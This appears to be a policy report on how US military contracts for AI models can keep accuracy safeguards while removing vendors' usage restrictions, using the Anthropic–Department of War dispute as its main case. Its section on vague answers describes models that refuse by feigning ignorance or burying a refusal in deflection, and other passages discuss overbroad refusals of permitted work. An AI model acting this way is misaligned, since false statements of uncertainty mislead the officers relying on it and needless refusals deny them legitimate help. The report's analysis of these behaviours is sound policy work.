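# Separating calibration safeguards from content restrictions in military AI procurement

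## The two kinds of safeguard and how the US military buys AI models

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to whatever a user types. Armed forces now buy them to help with logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and choosing targets. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense ("the Department"), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. It signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter that the Department had released virtually no details of the terms.

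Vendors ship these models with two kinds of safeguard. Some keep answers accurate and clear about uncertainty. Others make a model refuse work that the vendor does not want it to do. The 2026 dispute between the Department and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was about limits on use. But a vendor can build both kinds of safeguard into the same model, so a buyer who wants to remove the limits needs to know what else might be removed with them.

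### One request, three answers

Suppose an intelligence officer gives a model twelve field reports on an enemy airfield and asks it to rank the airfield's three fuel depots for drone strikes, fullest first. None of the reports gives a fuel level.

One model answers that the northern depot comes first because it holds 40,000 litres, but nothing in the reports supports that figure. This is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. If the model also states that it is 95 percent sure, but only 60 percent of the answers it gives with that confidence are right, it is overconfident as well. The two faults are separate, because a model can hallucinate a figure but label it a guess. That does the officer much less harm than the same figure stated as fact.

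Another model replies that it cannot rank the depots because the reports contain no fuel levels. This is abstention, which means declining to answer because the information is missing or too uncertain. Now suppose the officer has miscounted and the reports describe only two depots. A model that points this out has made a premise check, which means it tested an assumption in the question and said that the assumption was false. The model may still be able to answer after a premise check. If the reports gave fuel levels, it could correct the count and rank the two depots.

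A third model declines because the request is about planning an airstrike. This is a refusal, meaning that the model treats the request as unsafe or against policy. It would have declined even if the reports had listed the exact contents of every depot. The consumer version of ChatGPT did much the same when a reporter asked for help prioritising drone targets, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Its reply began, "I can't provide a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes."

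The refusal comes from a content restriction, a limit on what a model will help with that is based on the vendor's policy or values rather than doubt about the facts. The abstention and the premise check come from a calibration safeguard, which is any training, tool or rule that keeps a model's answers accurate and its stated confidence in line with how often it is right. The term "calibration" comes from forecasting, where it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain. This report uses the term a little more broadly than statisticians do, to include guards against fabrication.

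The abstention and the refusal look alike to a busy officer because neither produces a ranking. Both also lower the answer rate, the share of requests that a model answers, correctly or not. Contract drafters can also confuse the two. The Intercept obtained a contract document under which OpenAI would deliver "Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Department both deny that the phrase is in the executed contract, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording in a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The document did not describe the requests that the models should stop refusing. A tester who scored every non-answer as a refusal would rate a model that abstained because it had no fuel levels below one that made up a figure of 40,000 litres.

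### Where a safeguard can sit

Either kind of safeguard can sit in any of four places, and a different party controls each.

| Place | A calibration safeguard there | A content restriction there | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice in admitting that the sources lack an answer | A trained refusal to help make nerve agents | The developer, or anyone to whom it gives the means to retrain the model |
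| Standing instructions | "Cite a report for every figure" | "Do not discuss strike planning" | Whoever runs the application: vendor, integrator or military office |
| Runtime filter | Software that compares citations with the source documents | Software that blocks requests to track named citizens | Whoever operates the filter |
| Contract | A minimum score on an accuracy test | The vendor's rules on permitted uses | Both parties together, or the government alone where the terms allow it |

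Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Of the four places, it is the hardest for a customer to reach. Judge Gregory Katsas gave examples from Claude in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling that upheld the Department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. A customer would find a general disposition to weigh harms much harder to identify and remove than a narrow ban on weapons recipes.

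Training also recurs with each new version. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), when Anthropic gave assurances that it had no remote "kill switch", the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour afresh in each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges were considering content restrictions, but the same point applies to accuracy, because one version passing the Department's tests is weak evidence about how accurate the next will be. The ruling may not be final, as former officials asked the court in October to reconsider (Brandi Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026).

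A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of an application places before every conversation. Anyone with access to the application's settings can rewrite it in minutes. But a model may follow it unevenly, and an instruction to help with every request may not undo a refusal that the developer trained into the model.

A runtime filter is separate software that screens requests or answers while the model is in use. Whoever controls the servers controls the filter, and OpenAI has made this control central to its arrangement with the Department. OpenAI states in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates the classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden), and keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the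 procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) asks what happens when that stack blocks a use that the contract permits, a question the published excerpts do not settle.

The contract is the only one of the four places with no direct effect on the model. Two kinds of contract term matter most. The first is the usage policy, the vendor's written rules on what customers may do with its model. When OpenAI announced its first agreement with the Department in June 2025, for example, it said all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025).

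An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the vendor's own policy prohibits it. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to include such language in its AI contracts. OpenAI's published terms permit use "for all lawful purposes".

The Department can therefore get a usage policy removed from a contract and still receive a model that refuses its requests. Removing the policy doesn't change the model's weights, standing instructions or filters unless another term requires the vendor to change them. A vendor can also promise accuracy in writing and deliver a model that makes things up. The outcome then depends on what the buyer can do about the broken promise.

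### Three buying routes and their dispute rules

Whether a safeguard is enforceable depends on how the Department bought the model. Tillipman argues that nobody can tell whether a limit on use is enforceable without knowing who holds the contract, what kind of legal instrument it is and how the model reaches the user. The same is true of a promise of accuracy.

The ordinary route is a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchases. Most federal AI buying uses the FAR's procedure for commercial products, which starts from the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The government may ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and often wants more money. An agency that adds an AI feature to an existing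 software licence generally inherits that licence's terms, and one that orders from the General Services Administration's central catalogue inherits the terms the Administration negotiated. A fully negotiated FAR contract allows tailored terms, but it is slow, so agencies in a hurry avoid it.

Tillipman adds that the commercial route also makes it hard for the government to obtain terms it needs, such as audit rights and transparency about the product. This point was mostly absent from the public argument about vendor restrictions. Vendors would presumably also resist a demand that a model meet a stated error rate, because it goes beyond what other customers get.

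The Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure for resolving disputes under FAR contracts. The government can end a contract for its own convenience or direct changes to the work, and the contractor typically has to keep working and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes the standard clause, which obliges the contractor to "proceed diligently" while a dispute arising under the contract is pending. A vendor that objects to how the Department is using its model therefore has little chance of stopping that use in time. When the complaint is about hallucination, the Department is the aggrieved party and is in a stronger position, because it can end the contract. It may still struggle to recover its money, which would be much easier if the contract contained an accuracy requirement that the vendor had failed to meet.

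An Other Transaction agreement is not subject to the FAR. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* defines it as a legally binding instrument other than a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The Department uses such agreements for research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype, and it used them for its 2025 awards to the four AI companies. According to the Pentagon's notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, Anthropic's agreement has a value of $200 million, but the Department committed only about $2 million at signing. HigherGov also lists OpenAI's agreement, which has been extended to June 2027.

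Here the parties write most of the rules themselves. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) warns its own negotiators that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply and that no statutory process exists for resolving disagreements about terms or performance. It advises them to settle in the text:

- whether the government may change terms unilaterally, and whether the company then gets paid for the change;
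- who may terminate, on what conditions and with how much notice;
- what the government recovers on termination, for instance its investment or rights in the software;
- how a disagreement moves up the chain before anyone goes to court.

If the negotiators leave these out, the parties may struggle even to find a forum for their disputes. McDowell's *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* calls disputes over the performance of these agreements a "jurisdictional black hole". It proposes requiring a clause that entitles a party to money, so that the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, can take the case.

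This freedom is useful for accuracy. The Guide recommends that the Department define its criteria for a successful prototype before it chooses one for production, and those criteria could include a test for fabricated answers without a dispute over customary commercial practice. If the Department then buys the finished product under a FAR contract, the Contract Disputes Act applies again, so the rules for resolving disputes over the same model can change between prototype and production.

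The remaining way to buy a model is through an integrator, a company that builds another firm's model into the system the military uses. In March 2026 the military was using Claude on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the data-analysis company Palantir. The Department's contract is then with the integrator, which has its own commercial agreement with the developer. Tillipman notes that the developer's direct agreement with the government, if it has one, may not determine how the military uses the model in the field. A developer that objects to a use may have to take it up with the integrator. A Department office that finds invented citations also complains to the integrator, though the cause may lie in weights that only the developer can alter or in standing instructions that the integrator wrote. An accuracy term in the integrator's contract with the Department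 applies to the developer only if it is passed down, and the Guide suggests that negotiators consider which terms the main contractor must pass down to its suppliers.

On all three routes, a vendor's last resort is to terminate the contract, if it has that right. OpenAI has said it could do so if the government broke the terms. Tillipman doubts that this right is of much use, because termination withdraws the whole technology and comes after the contested use has happened. Termination is also a poor remedy for inaccuracy, since a commander who loses the model over its false answers also loses its accurate ones.

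It has been hard to establish which route governs the most sensitive uses. OpenAI did not name the legal instrument when it announced its classified deployment in February 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes papers released since then, which suggest that it was an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement. If so, the terms are whatever the two sides negotiated. The government released more than 400 pages on the four companies' deals but blacked out the descriptions of later deliverables and an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the blacked-out text deals with accuracy.

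An "any lawful use" clause does not address calibration. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) treats lawfulness as a minimum that leaves technical safety standards open, and lists the unreliability of current models as a separate problem. For example, it can be lawful to rank three fuel depots using a number that a model made up. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues for using purchases to turn policy aims into specific technical and contractual requirements, and the Department has already used its buying power in this way against vendors' limits on use. Should a contract that removes content restrictions also protect calibration safeguards, or even require them?

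## Deciding which kind a given safeguard is

A contract can keep one kind of safeguard and remove the other only if both parties can tell them apart. The labels in a vendor's documents are little help, because "safety" and "guardrail" can mean either kind. The model's own explanations for refusing aren't much better. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful requests each, and 23 percent of the refusals gave no reason.

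A more dependable method is to change one thing about a request and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The four questions below build on this method. The procedure is this report's own synthesis, not an official test.

### Four questions, in order

Start by ruling out plain incapacity. An application with no image input cannot read a satellite photograph, and that is a gap in the product rather than a safeguard. The nearest published scheme comes from von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?* They divide refusals into those where a model cannot comply and those where it should not, and their "cannot" group includes missing abilities alongside false premises and missing information. A contract drafter needs to take the missing abilities out of that group, then ask:

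1. Would better evidence make the model answer? Run the request twice, once as the officer wrote it and once with the missing facts supplied. A model that abstained over the three fuel depots should rank them once the reports contain fuel levels. A model that refused will decline both times.
2. Can someone score the behaviour against known facts? A tester can check how many depots the reports mention. There is no answer key for whether a model ought to help plan a strike.
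3. Does the behaviour change with the user's purpose or authority? Keep the facts fixed and change only who is asking and why. A tank holds the same number of litres whether a general or a journalist asks about it, so a calibration safeguard should treat them alike.
4. Who is competent to overrule it? For a calibration safeguard, it is someone who knows more about the subject, such as an analyst with newer imagery. For a content restriction, it is someone with the authority to permit the use.

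A calibration safeguard should produce the answers "yes", "yes", "no" and "an expert". The opposite pattern suggests a content restriction. But the answers are not equally strong evidence. A badly tuned calibration safeguard may keep abstaining after the officer has supplied the fuel levels. The scoring question comes next because, if the answer is in the sources, the abstention is an error. Some content restrictions, such as a ban on helping with nerve agents, apply to everybody, so a "yes" to the third question is stronger evidence than a "no".

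The Department and Anthropic fought over the last question. In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, said the Department would not "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond what Congress had passed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Congress can decide what a contractor must permit, but it can't decide a question of fact, such as how much fuel is in a tank.

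Both kinds of safeguard can contribute to a single reply. Von Recum and colleagues dropped mutually exclusive categories for this reason. Their example is a request for a graphic image, which a text-only model declines both because it cannot draw and because its policy forbids the content. The procedure therefore has to classify the reasons behind a reply, and it must be run once for each reason.

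### Three easy cases

| | An invented grid reference | A battalion that does not exist | A question about explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard | Software blocks coordinates that appear in no source | The model replies that it finds no record of the battalion | The model declines to tell an army engineer how much explosive will breach a wall |
| Would better evidence make it answer? | Yes, a report containing the coordinates | Yes, a list of enemy units that includes the battalion | No, it declines even with the field manual attached |
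| Can someone score it? | Yes, against the sources | Yes, against the list | No |
| Does purpose or authority matter? | No | No | Yes, if the vendor exempts verified military users |
| Who can overrule it? | An analyst who has the right coordinates | An analyst who knows the enemy's units | Whoever may authorise the use |
| Kind | Calibration safeguard | Calibration safeguard (a premise check) | Content restriction |

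Even these cases have complications. A good premise check reports that the model found no record of the battalion, without claiming that the battalion does not exist, since the enemy may have raised it last month. The engineer might get a reply that explains the calculation but asks how thick the wall is. A calibration safeguard prompts that question, so a clause that removes refusals about explosives should not remove such questions.

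### A ban on autonomous weapons, defended as a reliability limit

Anthropic set two limits on the Department's use of Claude. Its limit on mass domestic surveillance is easy to classify because the company defended it by appealing to democratic values. The other limit, on powering fully autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without a human, is harder to classify. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and said the company had offered to work with the Department on making them more reliable (Amodei, 2026).

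This ban may be a calibration safeguard, because better evidence about Claude might have lifted it, at least if the offer of joint research was sincere. It resembles a content restriction in that better evidence about a particular target would not have lifted it. The statement gives no error rate and names no test that a model would have to pass. Testers could measure how often a model picks the wrong target, but they could not judge whether it was "reliable enough" until somebody decided what error rate was acceptable.

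Purpose seemed to matter. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael said he had put scenarios to Anthropic one at a time, including a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond and a swarm of drones. By his account, the company offered an exception each time, but he decided that exceptions would not work because he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his version.

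If Michael's account is right, the limit changed with the user's purpose, as content restrictions often do. One might reply on Anthropic's behalf that this is weak evidence, because a genuine reliability limit would change too. Michael himself called the missile intercept low-risk, since it happens in space and the target is a weapon. An error there would do far less harm than an error in a crowded street, so a model could be reliable enough for one and not the other.

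Amodei also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot exercise the critical judgement of trained troops, an objection that no accuracy test could easily settle. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues wanted more arguments of this kind. In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, they complain that Anthropic argued mainly from reliability, and that this leaves open the use of autonomous weapons once the technology improves and distracts from deeper objections to letting AI make targeting decisions.

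As Anthropic described it, the limit is a content restriction, because it banned a whole category of use and came with no test. The parties could turn most of it into an accuracy requirement by agreeing on trials, a maximum error rate for each type of target and a retest for every new version of the model. They could then openly debate, as a matter of policy, anything Anthropic still wanted to forbid after a model passed.

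### A chatbot that called a strike illegal

GenAI.mil is the Department's chatbot service for its staff. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Grok and ChatGPT joined it the following August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

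*Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* (Wilkins) describes a screenshot posted on Reddit by a user who tested the service on the law of war within minutes of its launch. The user asked about a hypothetical commander who orders a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then orders another to blow up two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The reply called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member would have to disobey it. An anonymous screenshot is thin evidence, but Straight Arrow News found a military source with access to the service who reported a similar answer.

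The hypothetical closely resembled a real attack of 2 September 2025, which Defense Secretary Hegseth had defended. The model had answered a legal question rather than declining it, and a tester can compare that answer with the Department's own rules. An official who disliked the answer might still attribute it to the vendor's values. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* quotes the Department's Law of War Manual, which protects shipwrecked people from attack as long as they need help and refrain from any hostile act. On the facts in the prompt, the model's answer about the survivors was right.

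An officer could properly get a different answer by changing those facts, such as by adding that the survivors were shooting. The officer's rank should make no difference. A military lawyer could overrule the model by pointing to a rule it had missed, but a commander could not overrule it simply by disagreeing. The reply is therefore a product of accuracy, and the Department could suppress it only by making the model worse at reporting the Department's own manual.

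The rest of the reply is less well supported. It described "several" of the commander's actions as clear violations, but the prompt did not establish whether the United States was in an armed conflict with the traffickers. The administration maintains that it is, and Just Security's analysis rejects the claim. The Department has also argued that the real second strike was aimed at drugs still in the wreck, with the survivors as collateral damage. Just Security rejects that too, but a model asked about the real attack ought to report the dispute over the strike's purpose. A calibration test should check whether the model uses words like "clear" and "unambiguously" only when that much confidence is justified.

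Dorsey and colleagues raise the harder problem of who decides what is lawful when the executive branch judges its own conduct. The Department could reasonably give a model its official legal opinions and have it report them as the Department's position. But instructing the model to present a contested opinion as settled law would degrade a calibration safeguard.

The analysis would be different if the model had refused to draft the order for the second missile, because that would be a refusal to help with an act. Von Recum and colleagues accordingly put legal compliance on the "should not" side. The same legal knowledge can therefore support both an accurate answer and a content restriction, and a contract can treat the two separately.

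### A vague answer that hides a refusal

An officer might ask a model where an enemy radar has gaps in its coverage and get back three paragraphs on the history of radar, a remark that coverage depends on many factors, and a suggestion to consult a specialist. This response could reflect honest uncertainty, or it could be a refusal.

A good practical test is whether the user could do what they wanted help with after reading the answer. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond when users ask for help getting around unjust rules, uses this test and classes a long reply that fails it as a deflection. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a more misleading version, "feigned ignorance", in which a model claims not to know well-established facts to avoid a topic. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, about a tenth of the refusals were implicit, meaning the model never directly said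 no. The experiment used harmful civilian requests, so the share in military work could be quite different.

Neither test alone shows why the answer was useless, but the first question of the procedure can. The officer gives the model the radar's full technical manual and asks again. If the model lacked facts, its answer should now be specific. If it stays vague, the officer asks something harmless from the same chapter, such as how often the antenna needs servicing. If the model gets that right, it can evidently read the manual, and its vagueness about coverage probably comes from the subject.

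A refusal worded as uncertainty does more damage than an open one. An officer who gets an open refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who reads "the coverage is uncertain" may conclude that nobody knows where the gaps are. The content restriction has then produced a false statement of uncertainty, which calibration safeguards exist to prevent. Testers who look only for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss this kind of refusal.

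### Two defence arguments that come close

Before the dispute with Anthropic became public, at least two publications had argued for something close to this separation. One was *Military AI needs guardrails*, a September 2025 Defense One essay by Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Eoyang accepts that a guardrail that discourages users from killing people is out of place in an army, but warns that removing every guardrail without a suitable replacement could have severe consequences. Eoyang therefore calls on policymakers and AI companies to adapt the guardrails, and distinguishes technical risks in AI systems from human behaviour and queries that need limits.

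That line differs from the one between calibration and content. Eoyang's technical risks are mostly about hackers, who might steal credentials or alter a system's output, and the essay does not discuss fabrication or overconfidence. Many of the proposed replacements are content restrictions that the military would choose for itself. For example, a model might refuse to give a disgruntled service member a plan for selling classified data, or it might alert the chain of command. A clause removing "all refusals" would also rule out refusals that the Department may want.

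Khlaaf and West (2025) come closer to addressing accuracy in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They explain that in traditional engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets. Engineers demonstrate safety for a specific use, with evidence about properties such as reliability and robustness. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced this meaning with "alignment" and tests of general capability, which concern a system's goals and how people might misuse it.

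The paper's best example is the "safety case", an engineering term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular setting. According to the paper, AI companies now apply the term to claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a catastrophe or how likely one may be. General benchmark scores are also too unspecific. No aviation authority certifies "vehicles" in general, and a general score likewise cannot show that a model is fit to identify targets.

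This confusion has political consequences. Khlaaf and West point to a 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" while calling for reliable power plants. Reliability used to be part of what safety meant. Once officials associate "safety" with a company's worries about misuse, they can discard reliability work along with those worries. However, the paper offers no way to sort individual safeguards. Nor does it argue for giving the military a better-calibrated chatbot, since Khlaaf and West consider current models unfit for warfighting.

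### Objections to drawing the line

An objection to the procedure, also from Khlaaf and West, is that deciding how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. Facts about fuel depots can't determine whether a model should answer at 70 percent confidence or wait for 95. If the objection is right, calibration safeguards contain values too.

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer, loses *c* points for a wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining. If it has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50 percent if a wrong answer loses 1 point and 90 percent if it loses 9. Testers can check whether the model's estimate of *p* is accurate, but they cannot measure *c*, because it reflects how bad somebody considers a mistake.

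The parties can at least write that judgement down as a number and decide who sets it. Safety engineers already do this. Khlaaf and West reproduce a standard scale on which the lowest grade of system may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and the highest no more than 0.01 percent. They also cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who held that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide whether to accept them. On that view, a vendor has no special claim to set *c* for a strike planner. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society involved, so they would not leave the decision to the Department alone either.

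A vendor could also present a restriction based on its values as a reliability limit, because telling a general that the model isn't accurate enough is easier than telling him the company disapproves. The procedure cannot detect this insincerity, but the buyer can discourage it by asking which test result would lift the limit and putting the answer in the contract. A vendor whose only objection is its values must then either fail to name a test or risk losing the restriction if its model passes.

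The buyer, conversely, is tempted to call an inconvenient abstention ideology. In March 2026 Michael told CNBC that a company's "policy preference that is baked into the model" could leave troops with ineffective weapons, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. That claim is too broad to test. The Department should have to name the behaviour it objects to, just as the vendor should have to name its test.

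Breunig (2026) makes a more careful version of Michael's point in *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment*. Breunig agrees with Anthropic's limits but calls the argument over usage terms a red herring. Breunig argues that every model has judgement built into it, because developers make deliberate choices in post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. Large buyers will therefore want to audit and influence that stage. Breunig notes that Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit its published constitution. If judgement is built into the whole model, classifying its safeguards one by one may miss most of the choices that matter.

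This is partly right. A model that condenses twelve field reports into a page has to choose what to put first, and that choice can't be classified using the four questions. A military buyer therefore has good reason to ask how the developer trained the model. But an invented grid reference is wrong under any constitution, and a buyer can test for it without deciding what the model's values should be.

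Research on how models work internally gives some support to each side. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that these two kinds of refusal become distinct in a model's final layers, where one aligns with signals about knowledge and the other with signals about norms. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found them distinct, but when the researchers suppressed abstention in three models, the models began answering harmful requests that they would otherwise have declined. The Department wants to do the reverse, removing refusals while keeping abstention, and this result does not show whether that would work. Given the result, though, even a drafter who has sorted every safeguard correctly cannot assume that a developer can remove one kind from the weights and leave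 the other intact.

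## What policy and the "any lawful use" rule require of each kind

After sorting a model's safeguards, a drafter needs to know which ones US policy already requires and which it rules out. Officials wrote the main rules at different times and for different purposes, and none of them distinguished calibration safeguards from content restrictions. Even so, officials consistently ask for truthful, tested models without saying how accurate the models must be, while their order against vendors' usage policies is explicit and has a deadline.

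### The five ethical principles of 2020

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for the Department's use of AI. The operative words are:

- Responsible: staff will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the Department will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
- Traceable: the relevant staff will understand the technology, with the help of "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".
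- Reliable: AI systems will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Department will test their "safety, security, and effectiveness" within those uses for as long as it keeps them.
- Governable: the Department will be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

Of the five principles, reliability is the closest to a calibration requirement. Checking whether a model invents fuel levels when it ranks depots is a test of effectiveness within a defined use. Traceability also helps, because an analyst can audit an answer that cites its source. None of the five supports a refusal based on a vendor's policy. Governability comes closest because it covers the power to stop a system, but it gives that power to the Department.

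The reliability principle fits general-purpose chatbots badly because nobody can list "explicit, well-defined uses" for a service open to the Department's whole staff. An "any lawful use" clause widens the range of uses further. The principle and the clause are compatible only if the clause determines what the vendor may forbid and the Department still tests the model for each job before relying on it.

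The principles still appear to be in force. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes "Responsible AI" as the Department's way of implementing them. The deputy defense secretary reaffirmed them in May 2021, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy does not mention them, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent". The strategy does not cancel them either. But Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the Department's AI policy, to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, so the office could narrow the principles in practice without anyone repealing them.

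Few people are available to apply them. Officials told GAO that the Department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. That month, the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

### Directive 3000.09 and weapons that choose targets

The Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits such weapons and does not require a human to approve every shot. But designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons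 before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review, such as operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships from missile salvos.

The directive supports calibration more firmly than the 2020 principles do. Developers must verify their hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from its operator. This is close to a duty to abstain, although it applies when the weapon cannot stay within the commander's limits, whether or not there is doubt about the target.

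The directive also limits use, but the government wrote those limits, judges whether a weapon meets them, and can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Removing a vendor's usage policy from a contract doesn't change the directive's limits. A vendor that gives up its own ban on autonomous weapons gets no power under the directive to object to a waiver.

The directive's scope is narrow. A chatbot that ranks three fuel depots doesn't engage targets itself, so the directive doesn't require anyone to test whether it invents fuel levels, even if a pilot then bombs the depot it ranked first. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues argue in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that such decision-support tools have received far less international attention than autonomous weapons, and that their influence on targeting is hard to audit afterwards.

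The directive could change. Hegseth's strategy does not explicitly rescind the Department's long-stated preference for human control, as Defense One noted, but his order to align existing AI guidance could extend to it. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, which suggests that no revision had settled the matter by then. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, the Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. A contract that relies on the directive should specify whether it means the January 2023 version or the current one.

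### The order against "woke AI" and its rule on uncertainty

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

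The truth-seeking principle is the clearest support for calibration safeguards in any of these rules. It requires a model to indicate that the reports contain no fuel levels instead of making up a figure of 40,000 litres. It covers overconfidence less well, because a model that assigns 95 percent confidence to answers that are right 60 percent of the time has acknowledged some uncertainty, though far too little.

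The neutrality principle concerns vendors' values, but it covers only some content restrictions. Refusing to help make nerve agents is hardly partisan. An official might call a refusal to plan airstrikes ideological, but the order allows developers to keep ideological judgments that users can readily see.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions. Russell Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and contracting staff know the memo as M-26-04. It requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and to collect certain documents from every vendor. Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it. Sorted by the kind of safeguard they reveal, the main items look like this:

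| What the agency asks for | When | What it mostly reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's acceptable use policy | Always | Content restrictions |
| Summary "cards" on training, known risks and test scores | Always | Both kinds |
| A channel for reporting outputs that break the principles | Always | Calibration failures and bias |
| Steps taken in training that affect factual accuracy | If needed | Calibration safeguards |
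| Standing instructions for cases where information is incomplete or contradictory | If needed | Calibration safeguards |
| Types of output that safety filters restrict | If needed | Content restrictions |
| Test scores for honesty, or for accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions | If needed | Calibration safeguards |
| Features that make the model cite sources | If needed | Calibration safeguards |
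| Filters, instructions or retraining that a reseller or integrator added | If needed | Both kinds |

This is useful to a military buyer because a government document already lists factual accuracy and safety filters separately. Agencies must find out what content restrictions a vendor imposes, but Vought did not tell them to have those restrictions removed. Vought also observed in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same is surely true of most military work.

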